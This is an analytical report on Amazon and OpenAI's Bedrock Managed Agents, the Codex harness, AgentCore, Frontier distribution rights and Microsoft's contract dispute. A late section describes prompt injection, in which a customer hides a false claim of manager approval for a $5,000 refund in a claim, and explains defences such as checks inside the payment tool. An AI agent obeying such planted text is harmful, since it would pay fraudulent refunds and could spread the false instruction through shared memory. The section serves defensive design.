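On 28 April Amazon and OpenAI (2026) announced Bedrock Managed Agents in limited preview. Neither company's statement used the February name, "stateful runtime environment", but The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* identifies it as the same service. The features the companies described support this. Amazon listed memory that lasts across sessions, an identity for each agent and a choice of computing environments, which closely match three of the four items from February. OpenAI said agents would maintain context and carry out multi-step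 workflows, which covers the fourth.

The two are therefore almost certainly the same product, although it may not be finished. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’* that in September Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, described an "ongoing engineering project" with OpenAI to build a next-generation harness for managed agents.

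| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 27 February | AWS and OpenAI announce the Stateful Runtime Environment |
| 28 April | Bedrock Managed Agents enters limited preview |
| June | AWS's own agent harness, which works with many models, becomes generally available |
| 10 September | OpenAI opens its Agents API to all developers in public beta |
| 29 September | OpenAI includes Bedrock Managed Agents in the launches at its developer conference |
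| 1 December | OpenAI lists Bedrock Managed Agents as in public preview |

The preview probably became public at the September conference. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) lists the service among the day's updates but does not mention its release stage.

Amazon and OpenAI released a limited preview two months after promising a launch, which kept their promise if a preview counts as a launch. Businesses that want a finished product have waited more than nine months. Businesses often avoid using previews for important work because the supplier can still change the product and may not guarantee that it stays available.

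The wait is long by AWS's standards. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness is now generally available* (2026) describes a similar service that went from preview to general availability between April and June. Codex and OpenAI's models entered limited preview on Bedrock on the same day as Managed Agents and became generally available that summer. AWS and OpenAI have not explained why Managed Agents is taking longer. Joint development may be slower, and a service that acts on a customer's systems for days needs more testing than one that answers single requests.

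### The Codex harness

Besides the models, the two main parts of Bedrock Managed Agents are OpenAI's Codex harness and AWS's AgentCore. The harness runs the agent's loop. It sends the model the context and a list of tools, carries out the tool call in the model's reply, adds the result to the context, and repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs input.

OpenAI first built the harness for coding, but its loop also suits other work. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) is the best account of what the harness can do. The announcement covers the version OpenAI hosts, so the Bedrock version may lack some features or get them later.

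The harness handles long tasks through compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session approaches that limit, the harness compresses the earlier part and keeps the information the agent needs to continue. A refund claim would rarely reach the limit, but an investigation of several thousand claims could. Compaction can, however, leave out a detail that later turns out to matter.

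It also reduces how much the model has to read. Tool descriptions take up space, and a large company may have hundreds of tools, so the harness can search for the relevant ones and load only those. The model can also write a short program that makes many tool calls and filters the results. To find out whether other customers received broken coffee machines from the same batch, it could use code to search 500 claims and read only the 12 that match.

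For larger jobs, the main agent can hand separate pieces of work to subagents, each with its own context. One might check the delivery records while another reads the supplier's warranty. The main agent then combines their findings. This can save time, but the retailer pays for every subagent's tokens.

OpenAI publishes the harness's code, so developers can see how it coordinates model calls, tools and context. This helps them work out why an agent did something unexpected. The public code does not cover AWS's part of the service.

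Amazon's launch text also mentions "skills that encode procedures". A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with files or small programs, that an agent uses when it needs them. The retailer could write one for refunds that states the $200 limit and the evidence a customer must provide. Staff can review and correct a skill as they would any other document.

### AgentCore and the life of a session

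The harness needs a computer where the agent can run commands and work with files. AgentCore, AWS's general platform for agents, provides one by default. AgentCore works with any model. Its Runtime component supplies the computing, and its Memory component stores information for later sessions. Other components handle identity, connections to tools, web browsing and monitoring.

AgentCore Runtime keeps each session separate, so an agent working on one customer's claim cannot access files from another's. AWS first built it around microVMs, small virtual machines that start quickly and share no memory. AWS says that the service saves checkpoints so an agent can recover after an interruption, and that it can scale to thousands of sessions within seconds.

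However, AWS describes session state there as "ephemeral" and tells developers to keep context they need for longer in AgentCore Memory. A newer version of the platform starts agents from a snapshot to speed up startup, but the snapshot is of the prepared software environment, not the agent's work on a task.

In the refund case, the manager takes 48 hours, but a microVM can run one invocation, meaning one continuous piece of work, for at most eight. Tarre (2026), in *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*, reports that AWS added a second option in August, in which sessions run on ordinary AWS servers and can last up to 14 days, which would cover the wait.

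But keeping a server running for two days would be wasteful. If the agent works for five minutes before the approval and five minutes after, it is active for about 0.35% of the time. A better design saves the session, shuts down the server and starts a new one when the manager answers. The Codex harness suits this design because it stores the session separately from the environment where the agent runs commands. The longer sessions are more useful for agents that work continuously, such as one that monitors a warehouse.

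The server option also gives up some separation between agents. According to AWS, up to 20 agents can share one session, and the servers run in the customer's own account and count towards its limits. Sharing a session makes sense for agents that cooperate on one job, but a retailer would not want agents serving 20 of its customers to share one.

These are AgentCore's limits, and they may not all apply to Bedrock Managed Agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* doesn't give a maximum session length, a list of regions or a limit on the number of agents. Wood expects agents to run for "hours, days, weeks, years", but a year is about 26 times the length of AgentCore's longest supported session on one server. An agent could run for a year only if the runtime repeatedly saved its work and moved it to a new machine.

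### Permissions, logs and the location of data

In the stateless design, the retailer's software often uses the same credentials for every task. Bedrock Managed Agents gives each agent its own AWS identity, with permissions that specify which actions it can take on which resources. *Codex on Amazon Bedrock Goes GA* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example of permissions that only let developers who use Codex list the available models and call GPT-5.5.

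The refund agent needs only a little more than that. It could have permission to read orders and submit refund requests, but not to change prices or read employee records. A developer could set the same limits around a stateless API, but the managed service makes them the normal arrangement. This is useful because people in a hurry tend to give software more access than it needs.

An AWS identity directly controls access only to systems on AWS. If the retailer's payment provider runs outside AWS, the agent needs another credential, such as an API key, and the payment provider decides what that credential allows. AgentCore can store such credentials and connect to common login systems, including Okta and Microsoft's Entra ID.

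Giving the agent its own identity also raises the question of whether it should act with its own rights or those of the person using it. Suppose a new employee cannot issue refunds but can instruct an agent that can. Unless the system also checks who made the request, the employee can issue refunds through the agent. A login system can pass the employee's identity to the agent's tools, but the retailer has to make the tools check it.

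The service also logs every action, according to Amazon. For the refund, the log should show that the agent looked up the order, requested approval and issued the payment only after the manager answered. An auditor could check that sequence without relying on the agent's own account. The log is less useful for explaining why the model considered the claim valid, because it records only actions.

The model runs entirely on Bedrock, and AWS says the runtime also stays inside AWS. OpenAI's *Agents API* explains that OpenAI's own hosted version, by contrast, keeps session state at OpenAI, stores data only in the United States and does not support zero data retention, under which the supplier keeps none of the customer's content. These limits apply even if the customer keeps the agent's files and runs its commands on its own machines. A European bank with strict rules on where its data goes might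 therefore be unable to use the Agents API. The Bedrock service could suit it better if AWS offers it in the right region.

Salesforce's Joe Inzerillo says in a statement on AWS's product page that "data never leaves AWS". That is true of the model and the runtime, but an agent sends data out of AWS when it emails a customer or calls an outside payment provider.

### Prices

AWS's product page for Bedrock Managed Agents lists no prices. Customers will probably pay mainly for tokens and computing. OpenAI charges for its Agents API only through the tokens and tools that agents use, and AWS charges for AgentCore Runtime by usage. AWS could price Managed Agents the same way or add a fee for running the harness.

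Wood told Haranas that the two companies wanted agents with a "very, very low marginal cost" and that customers would pay for them only while using them. A company could then have one agent for each employee, customer or transaction. That plan depends on waiting agents costing almost nothing. If 10,000 refund claims each needed ten minutes of active work and a two-day wait for approval, keeping a machine on for every claim during the wait would take 480,000 machine-hours, while the active work would take fewer than 1,700.

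Tokens could still make such a plan expensive. An agent that checks its task every few minutes for a month would process its context thousands of times, even if nothing had happened. Waking the agent only when something changed, such as when the manager answered, would be much cheaper.

### What customers report

The companies that AWS and Amazon quote in support of Bedrock Managed Agents do not report results. Ben Kus of Box, which stores and manages business documents, said at the launch that the service "will result in" agents that learn over time and meet companies' governance requirements. Inzerillo praised its security. Neither gave a failure rate, a cost or a number of completed tasks, and both companies hope to sell their own products for use with the service.

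OpenAI's Agents API uses the same harness. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI推出Agents API公测版，将Codex底层基础设施向开发者开放* that SafetyKit cut the cost of reviewing a case by 60% after moving to the API, and that Hypha reduced failed agent responses by 86%. Ciridae's score on its own evaluation rose from 0.71 to 0.85, and its agents responded four times as fast. Nash, a logistics company, runs thousands of agents on the API for hours or days at a time to manage deliveries.

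These are large improvements, and the Nash example suggests that the harness can handle long tasks at scale. But they come from satisfied customers, each comparing the product with whatever they used before. An 86% fall in failures could be from 10% of responses to 1.4%, or from 1% to 0.14%, a difference that would matter to a retailer issuing refunds. Hypha attributed its improvement to separating the harness from the environment where agents run code. Bedrock Managed Agents also has those two parts, so it may bring a similar benefit, but AWS's infrastructure could perform better or worse than OpenAI's.

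A useful test would run the same few hundred long tasks on Bedrock Managed Agents, the Agents API and a well-built stateless system, using the same model. It should interrupt some tasks by shutting down a machine or delaying an approval, and measure how many tasks each system finished correctly and the cost per correct result. Neither company's launch statement includes such figures.

### Dependence on AWS and OpenAI

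A customer that builds on Bedrock Managed Agents depends on both AWS's cloud and OpenAI's models. If OpenAI raises its prices or another developer releases a better model, the customer cannot simply switch the agent to a different model. Jay Modh, the chief executive of an AWS partner, told Haranas that large-scale adoption of AI would happen only through systems that work with many models and agents. He still welcomed OpenAI's arrival on AWS, which gives customers another choice.

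How hard it would be to leave depends on where the customer wants to go. A customer that wants to leave AWS but keep using OpenAI could move to the Agents API, which runs the same harness. OpenAI has partnered with Oracle, Cloudflare and seven other companies to supply computing environments for it. In February, Altman had compared AWS's position to Microsoft's exclusive rights over the stateless API. Whatever he meant, seven months later OpenAI was selling its own stateful agent service, which customers could use without AWS.

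A customer can also switch to another model while staying on AWS. AWS's own harness can use Google's Gemini as well as models on Bedrock and OpenAI's own service, and AWS says it can switch providers mid-session without losing context. AWS also announced a version for Anthropic's models, Claude Managed Agents, in December, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). Only a customer leaving both AWS and OpenAI at once would have to rebuild most of the system.

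Written instructions and skills are simple to copy, as are tools that use MCP, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. But even the easier moves take work, because another service will represent unfinished sessions, stored memories and AWS permissions differently. The retailer could avoid part of this problem by letting current claims finish on the old system and starting new ones elsewhere.

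The new agent would also behave differently. Amazon says OpenAI's models perform best with this harness because OpenAI designed it for them, so a customer that adapts its instructions to that combination may get worse results from a different model and harness. The customer would have to repeat its tests before letting the new agent handle refunds.

dgallitelli (2026) compares the three main ways to run agents on AWS and treats the choice as one between control and convenience. AgentCore Runtime leaves the developer to supply the agent's loop, AWS's own harness supplies a loop for many models, and Bedrock Managed Agents supplies one designed for OpenAI's. The objection about dependence is strongest for a company that expects to change models often. For one that has already settled on OpenAI and AWS, Managed Agents adds little dependence that it did not have before.

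### Errors in stored memory

Kus looks forward to agents that "continuously learn what works over time", but memory that lasts across sessions also preserves mistakes. If the agent misreads one case and stores the conclusion that customers don't need proof of purchase for coffee machines, it could approve bad claims for months. With a stateless API, the mistake would disappear at the end of the task unless the developer had saved it.

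Separating sessions stops one agent from reading another's files, but both can still draw on the same faulty memory. The log may help staff find when the mistake began, if it records what the agent wrote to memory. They would then have to correct the entry and check every refund that relied on it. AWS's product page does not describe how customers can inspect or correct what an agent has stored.

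The best protection is to limit what the agent learns from memory. The retailer can keep its refund rules in a skill that staff maintain and have the agent look up each order in the order system every time. Memory can then hold less important information, such as which manager usually answers quickly, where an error causes a delay rather than a $400 loss. The retailer gives up part of the benefit of an agent that learns, but that is probably a good trade for refunds.

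### Agents that follow malicious instructions

A customer could also mislead the agent on purpose through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read. For example, the customer might write in a refund claim that a manager has already approved $5,000. Models can resist many such attacks, but not all.

Any agent with tools has this weakness, but a stateful one gives the attacker more ways to exploit it. Its permissions remain in force between steps, and it may act on the false instruction days later, when nobody is watching. If the attacker's text reaches the agent's memory, it can also influence other customers' claims.

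AWS aims to limit the damage through narrow permissions, separate sessions and logs. For example, an agent with no access to employee records cannot leak them, whatever it reads in a claim. AgentCore can also enforce authorisation rules outside the model, so a misled agent cannot bypass them.

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, but they don't ensure that a permitted action is correct. The refund agent has to be able to issue refunds, so the retailer should put the check in the payment tool. The tool could reject any refund above $200 unless the approval system confirms that a manager approved that amount for that claim. The false sentence would then have no effect, because the tool would check the approval system instead of relying on what the agent reports. Smaller refunds would still be at risk, so the retailer would also need a daily limit on total refunds and someone to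 review unusual patterns.

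## OpenAI Frontier and AWS's exclusive right to distribute it

OpenAI launched Frontier on 5 February 2026 to let companies control what each of their AI agents can see and check whether it does its job well. A retailer that is happy with its refund agent, for example, will probably want more agents for deliveries, invoices or staff questions, and may buy some from other suppliers. Three weeks after the launch, the Amazon deal made AWS the "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" for Frontier. There is no public sign that AWS had started selling it by early December.

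### How Frontier works

*Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) compares agents to new employees, who must learn how the business works, get access to the right systems and receive feedback. Frontier has three layers beneath the agents, with security controls across all of them.

OpenAI calls the bottom layer "business context". It connects a company's data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications, so that all the agents work from the same information. If sales counts everyone who has placed an order as a customer, and finance counts only those who have paid, an agent that uses both systems also has to know the difference. Frontier is meant to hold that knowledge in one place, so that developers don't have to build it into every agent.

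The next layer, "agent execution", lets agents work with files, run code and use tools on the company's own machines, in its cloud account or on OpenAI's servers. The third layer evaluates their work, so that managers can see which agents do well and the agents can improve. OpenAI explains little about the scoring. In late February, The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with major consulting firms to push Frontier agent platform* noted that details were still scarce, and OpenAI's product page was hardly more specific in November.

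Each agent also has its own identity and permissions. OpenAI now describes a single access system for employees and agents that lets a company limit an agent to what a task requires and audit the agent's actions.

Companies can also add their own agents to Frontier, or agents from other suppliers. OpenAI started with six partners, including Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. OpenAI says Frontier uses open standards, so companies can keep the agents and data formats they already have. OpenAI does not explain how much control Frontier has over an agent that runs on another supplier's servers. Frontier can limit the data it passes to such an agent, but it probably can't monitor everything the agent does with it.

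### From first connection to a working agent

OpenAI's main example is an unnamed company whose engineers spent nearly half their time finding out why hardware tests had failed, which meant searching through logs, documents and code. OpenAI only outlines the project, so the details of permissions and evaluation below are an illustration based on Frontier's general design.

1. The company's engineers and OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers", who work inside customers' teams, choose the problem and agree on what counts as a correct diagnosis.
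2. They connect Frontier to the simulation logs, internal documents and code, so that an agent can trace a failed test to the component and software involved.
3. They give the agent an identity that can read those systems but cannot change the code.
4. When a test fails, the agent gathers the records, investigates, and reports the most likely cause and what to do next.
5. An engineer confirms or rejects the diagnosis, and the team uses the results to see which failures the agent gets wrong.
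6. When the agent is accurate enough, the team gives it more tests or lets it propose fixes.

OpenAI reports that the time needed to find the cause of a failure fell from about four hours to a few minutes, which saved thousands of engineering hours a year. Those figures imply that engineers had been investigating only a tiny share of the failures. At four hours each, 10,000 hours would cover 2,500 failures, and OpenAI says millions of tests failed. Many probably had the same cause, but an agent that takes minutes could still check far more of them, and the extra checks might be worth more than the hours saved. OpenAI does not say how often the diagnoses were right, and an engineer who follows a wrong one could easily lose more than four hours.

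OpenAI opens its announcement with other results, such as an increase of up to 5% in an energy producer's output. These results come from OpenAI's earlier work with businesses, so they are not evidence about Frontier.

### How Frontier and the runtime fit together

Bedrock Managed Agents runs each agent's work, such as the refund claim that waits for a manager, while Frontier manages the agents as a group. Frontier could give the refund agent and the delivery agent the same customer records, let the retailer compare their error rates, and show which agents still have access to the payment system.

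*The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026) gives the best indication of how Frontier and the runtime should work together. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, describes Frontier as the layer "governing all of a company's agents" and mentions the runtime as an example of how OpenAI fits into infrastructure that customers already have. A company would presumably run some of its agents on AWS and govern them from Frontier, along with agents that run elsewhere.

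However, the products overlap. Frontier has its own execution layer and memory, and AgentCore has its own identity and monitoring tools. A retailer that used both might end up with two identities and two logs for the same agent. The February announcement does not explain how to connect the two products.

### What "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" means

In February, both companies described AWS's right to distribute Frontier as exclusive, but the contract is not public. In ordinary English, "exclusive" means that no other company of the same kind as AWS can distribute Frontier. The announcement gives no end date or territory for this right.

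Because AWS's exclusive right covers only third-party distribution, OpenAI can still sell Frontier directly, even to AWS's customers, and can charge them less than AWS does unless the contract forbids it.

The word "cloud" bars Google Cloud and Oracle, as well as Microsoft, from selling Frontier. Oracle, one of the first companies to adopt Frontier, can use it in its own business but cannot sell it to its cloud customers. Consulting firms are not cloud companies, so the clause should not stop them from installing Frontier for clients. Databricks and Snowflake, which Dresser names as OpenAI's partners, are harder to classify because they sell data software that runs on other companies' clouds.

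A "distribution provider" sells a product but does not necessarily run it. AWS could sell Frontier and leave OpenAI to run it, or it could also run Frontier on its own servers.

The name "Frontier" also causes some confusion because OpenAI calls its most capable models "frontier models", and it released those on AWS in June. The June announcement covers the models and Codex, not the Frontier platform. It is unclear whether AWS's right would extend to a new OpenAI product with similar functions but another name.

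| Arrangement | Position under the published wording |
|---|---|
| OpenAI sells Frontier directly | Allowed |
| AWS sells Frontier | Allowed |
| Google Cloud or Oracle sells Frontier | Excluded |
| A Google Cloud customer buys Frontier from OpenAI and connects its data | Apparently allowed |
| A consulting firm installs Frontier for a client | Apparently allowed |
| Databricks or Snowflake sells Frontier | Unclear |

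The point in the fourth row limits the value of the exclusivity, which restricts who can sell Frontier much more than where customers can use it. OpenAI designed Frontier for companies whose systems are spread across several clouds. A bank that keeps its records on Google Cloud could still use Frontier, but it would need a contract with OpenAI and could not add Frontier to its Google bill.

The companies' statements about where Frontier runs are hard to reconcile. On the day of the Amazon deal, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that OpenAI's own products, "including Frontier, will continue to be hosted on Azure", Microsoft's cloud. But Amazon and OpenAI said the same day that the Trainium capacity would support demand for Frontier, so at least some of Frontier's work has to run on AWS.

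According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, customers who buy Frontier through Amazon will get it through Bedrock, while those who buy from OpenAI will get it through Azure. That would reconcile the two statements if the one with Microsoft concerned only direct sales. Alternatively, the management software may stay on Azure, with only the agents' calls to the models going to Bedrock. The difference matters to customers that have to keep their data inside AWS.

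The public documents also do not show what share of the price AWS would keep, whether it must sell a minimum amount, or whether OpenAI must give AWS access to Frontier by a certain date. It is also unclear whether the right still exists in its original form after OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement in April. But those two companies cannot cancel a right OpenAI gave to Amazon, so Google Cloud presumably still can't sell Frontier unless Amazon has agreed to a change.

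### Customers, partners and the missing AWS release

OpenAI's 1 December summary of what AWS customers could use listed its models, Codex, Bedrock Managed Agents and ChatGPT Enterprise, but not Frontier. AWS's *OpenAI on Amazon Bedrock* promotes the models and Managed Agents. In November, OpenAI's product page for Frontier did not mention AWS or give a price.

AWS probably does not offer Frontier yet, since a distributor with an exclusive right would normally advertise the product. Neither company has explained why it is not available, and they did not promise a date. AWS may instead be selling Frontier privately, since large companies often negotiate such purchases and OpenAI told interested customers in February to contact its sales staff.

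OpenAI promised to make Frontier more widely available "over the next few months". At launch it offered the platform to a limited set of customers and named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber as early adopters. BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile had tried the approach in pilots. In April, Dresser named Oracle, State Farm and Uber, all from the original list. On the November product page, OpenAI describes customers only by industry. One is a bank automating a back office that handles hundreds of millions of events a year. OpenAI has not said how many companies use Frontier.

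OpenAI has put more effort into finding people to install Frontier. Four days before the Amazon deal, OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) announced multi-year partnerships with four consulting firms. Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey help executives decide where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini also connect Frontier to clients' data and software. All four are setting up dedicated teams, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's engineers will join them on client projects.

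OpenAI later created the OpenAI Deployment Company with 19 investment firms, consultancies and system integrators. OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, an AI consulting firm, to supply the new company with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from the start. Its engineers now work with Frontier customers to design their systems and run agents.

The need for all these people may help explain the missing AWS release. A developer can start using a model on Bedrock without outside help, but a company that buys Frontier needs engineers to connect its systems, set permissions and decide how to judge the agents. AWS would have to provide those engineers or rely on OpenAI and its partners for them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reports that the two companies launched a joint programme of forward deployed engineers on 1 December, which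 could make Frontier easier to sell through AWS.

OpenAI has kept the name Frontier, but the product's place in its plans is less clear than it was. In April, Dresser's plan for business customers had two main parts, Frontier and a single "superapp" for employees. OpenAI has since released other ways to use agents at work, including the Agents API and Presence, a service that *OpenAI's latest service wants to get your company build* (Hale, 2026) covered in July. By November, OpenAI was promoting Codex as it competed with Anthropic for business customers, according to *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. If Codex has become the main product for businesses, AWS's exclusive right to distribute Frontier is worth less than it seemed in February.

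### The value of the right to Amazon

Analysts disagreed about Frontier from the start. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* says that on its own, Frontier is "yet another agent builder and control tower tool". But the firm considers Frontier critical for OpenAI, which has to sell businesses more than models.

*OpenAI’s Memos, Frontier, Amazon and Anthropic* (2026) summarizes an argument by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who compares Frontier to Foundry, the data platform of the software company Palantir, and thinks OpenAI wants to own the system on which companies run all their AI. A company that keeps its business context, permissions and evaluation records in Frontier would find it hard to leave. If many companies kept them there, AWS's exclusive right to sell Frontier would be valuable, because each sale could bring AWS years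 of related business.

The direct income would still be small for AWS. If AWS sold $1 billion of Frontier a year and kept a tenth of the price, it would earn $100 million, about 0.05% of its annualised sales of $184 billion. AWS could earn more by running the agents, but OpenAI has already committed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity whether or not AWS sells Frontier. Frontier sales would mainly help to fill that capacity until demand exceeded it.

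Amazon's comments also suggest that Frontier was not its priority. In his statement for the February announcement, which Amazon published, Jassy mentioned the runtime, Trainium, the investment and demand for OpenAI's models, but not Frontier.

The right may be useful to Amazon mainly because it keeps Google from selling Frontier. Once AWS starts selling Frontier, it will be the only cloud provider through which companies can buy it. That could influence where some companies put new projects, but others can easily buy Frontier directly from OpenAI.

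### The value to OpenAI and the comparison with Anthropic

More than 100,000 organisations use Bedrock, according to InfoQ (2026), and their spending on OpenAI's models counts towards what they have committed to spend at AWS. Frontier needs access to a company's most sensitive systems, so it is likely to face a longer approval process than the models and would probably benefit even more from a seller that customers have already approved.

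Dresser made the case for AWS in an internal memo in April. According to GeekWire, she wrote that Microsoft had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many was Bedrock. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reports that she called demand since the Amazon deal "frankly staggering".

That is weak evidence of demand for Frontier. Runtime's *How OpenAI plans to win over the enterprise* takes her to mean demand for the Stateful Runtime Environment, which customers could not yet use. Enquiries about an unreleased product also may not lead to sales, and a head of sales has good reason to sound enthusiastic in a memo to staff.

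Competition with Anthropic gave OpenAI a stronger reason to work with Amazon. Anthropic's Claude became the first leading model family available on all three of the largest clouds in November 2025, when Microsoft added it to Azure, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. (The article discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board.) A business could then buy Claude from whichever of the three it already used. OpenAI's main models were not on AWS, the largest of the three, so Anthropic had an advantage with AWS customers that was unrelated to the quality of its models.

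This explains why OpenAI wanted its models on AWS, but not why it gave AWS an exclusive right to Frontier. Anthropic's advantage came from selling through several clouds, and exclusivity limits Frontier to one. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) describes OpenAI as betting that it can win more business customers by offering its models through whatever cloud they already use. By that reasoning, OpenAI should want Google Cloud to sell Frontier too.

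OpenAI most likely accepted the exclusivity to secure the whole deal. It gained $50 billion and a route to AWS's customers, and gave up selling Frontier through other clouds at a time when only a few companies were using it. It could still sell Frontier directly to the large companies most likely to want it, many of which already dealt with its sales staff. OpenAI would lose more sales if Frontier became popular with smaller businesses, which are more likely to buy software through their cloud provider than to negotiate with OpenAI.

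## Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's products and the April 2026 amendment

OpenAI had already promised Microsoft that developers would reach its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, when it made AWS the only outside cloud company allowed to sell Frontier. In March 2026 Microsoft was considering a lawsuit over the conflict. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights on 27 April, two months after the Amazon deal.

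### What Microsoft held in February 2026

Microsoft's rights came from an agreement of 28 October 2025, in which it supported OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the terms but not the contract. Microsoft held about 27% of the restructured company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. It could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any models built after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. The licence did not cover any consumer hardware OpenAI might make.

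Azure's exclusivity over OpenAI's programming interfaces (APIs) also lasted until AGI. OpenAI could develop products with other companies, but according to the summary, "API products developed with third parties will be exclusive to Azure." Products without an API could run on any cloud. OpenAI could also sell API access on any cloud to US national security agencies. It could release open-weight models, such as those AWS already offered on Bedrock, if the models met certain criteria.

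OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products on Azure. OpenAI had also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion cloud backlog, or about $281 billion. That is twice what OpenAI has committed to spend at AWS.

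### The joint statement of 27 February

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on the day of the Amazon deal that nothing announced that day changed their agreement. They said they had always expected collaborations like Amazon's, and that Microsoft was "excited to see what they build together".

Azure remained the only cloud for stateless APIs that give access to OpenAI's models (Microsoft, 2026). Stateless APIs treat each request as new. Azure would also host any stateless calls to those models that resulted from OpenAI's work with another company, and Microsoft and OpenAI named Amazon as an example. Frontier and OpenAI's other products would also stay on Azure.

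The February wording differs from the October summary, which separated API products from all others and did not use the word "stateless". A stateful API that OpenAI built with Amazon would belong on Azure under the October wording, but could apparently run on AWS under the February wording. The full contract may define these terms, but neither company has published it.

longform.social's *OpenAI launches stateful AI on AWS, signaling a control plane power shift* (2026), a repost of an InfoWorld article, quotes the consultant Wyatt Mayham as saying that the statement "reads like it was drafted by three law firms simultaneously". He thought the wording let OpenAI create a new category of product on AWS, beyond Microsoft's reach.

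### Why the Amazon deal centred on a stateful product

On the day of the deal, Constellation Research's *Amazon, OpenAI forge multi-faceted partnership* asked whether the deal was about distributing models or about the runtime. Amazon wanted both, but OpenAI could not yet let it distribute the models, because Microsoft had exclusive rights to the obvious product for Bedrock, a plain API to OpenAI's main models.

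A runtime that keeps an agent's context between steps gave AWS another product to sell. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI and Amazon argued that Microsoft's rights did not cover the runtime because its architecture was fundamentally stateful.

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims* relays a report that Amazon told employees never to say that the runtime "enables access" to OpenAI's models or "calls on" them, but let them say that OpenAI "powered" it. The forbidden wording closely resembles the joint statement, in which Microsoft claimed the stateless APIs that "provide access to" the models. Amazon seems to have been avoiding language that Microsoft could quote in court.

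Events after the April amendment suggest that the contract influenced the runtime's design. AWS announced plain access to OpenAI's models the next day, and its chief executive, Matt Garman, told Bloomberg Television that customers had wanted this "for a really long time", according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). But AWS and OpenAI kept developing the runtime after the legal reason for it had gone, so it was more than a way around Microsoft's rights.

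### One request from an agent on Bedrock

The refund agent from the earlier example shows where the two sides disagreed. After the order lookup, the runtime on Bedrock sends the claim, the refund rules and the order record to an OpenAI model, which returns an instruction for the agent to request a manager's approval.

The runtime as a whole is stateful because it stores the claim while the manager decides, but the request to the model looks stateless because it contains everything the model needs and the model retains nothing afterwards. So the answer depends on whether the contract applies to the whole product or to each call inside it.

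The table shows where each part could have run if Microsoft's exclusivity applied to each call, and where it could have run if a stateful product fell outside that exclusivity, as OpenAI and Amazon argued. Neither side published its interpretation in this much detail.

| Part of the work | Before 27 April, Microsoft's reading | Before 27 April, OpenAI and Amazon's reading | After 27 April |
|---|---|---|---|
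| Keeping the claim and the pending approval | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Looking up the order and paying the refund | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| The runtime's request to the model | Azure | AWS | AWS |
| A request from the retailer's own software straight to the model | Azure | Azure | AWS or Azure |

Microsoft could also have taken a stricter position based on the October summary. Because developers use AWS services through APIs, Microsoft could have argued that the entire runtime was an API product developed with a third party, and that even the stored claim therefore belonged on Azure.

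Even the reading in the table would have made the product unattractive to many customers. An agent that made 20 requests to the model would have sent the customer's data from AWS to Azure 20 times, which a bank might not allow. Microsoft would have earned money from the use of the model, and Amazon's Trainium chips would have been little used. Amazon and OpenAI had announced that the Trainium capacity would support the runtime, so they evidently expected the models to run on AWS.

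VentureBeat advised businesses to use Azure for standard tasks, such as summarising documents, and the AWS runtime for agents that need memory of weeks of work. This advice fits OpenAI and Amazon's reading.

### Microsoft's threat to sue

On 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. Reuters summarised the report but could not verify it (Tanna, 2026, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*). The main question was whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS without breaching its agreement with Microsoft, which required access to OpenAI's models to go through Azure.

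Microsoft executives reportedly thought that the AWS plan was not feasible and would violate the spirit of the agreement, if not the letter. They may have meant that any runtime still has to call a model, however much state it stores. Someone close to Microsoft said of a possible breach, "We will sue them". Publicly, Microsoft said it was confident that OpenAI would meet its obligations, according to Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026).

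OpenAI reportedly believed that the two agreements were compatible. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI and Amazon were building a system to work around the restrictions, but gives no details. Amazon did not respond to Reuters, and the clearest sign of its position is its guidance to staff. Because Amazon was not a party to the October agreement, Microsoft would probably have had to accuse it of interfering with that agreement, which is usually harder to prove than a breach.

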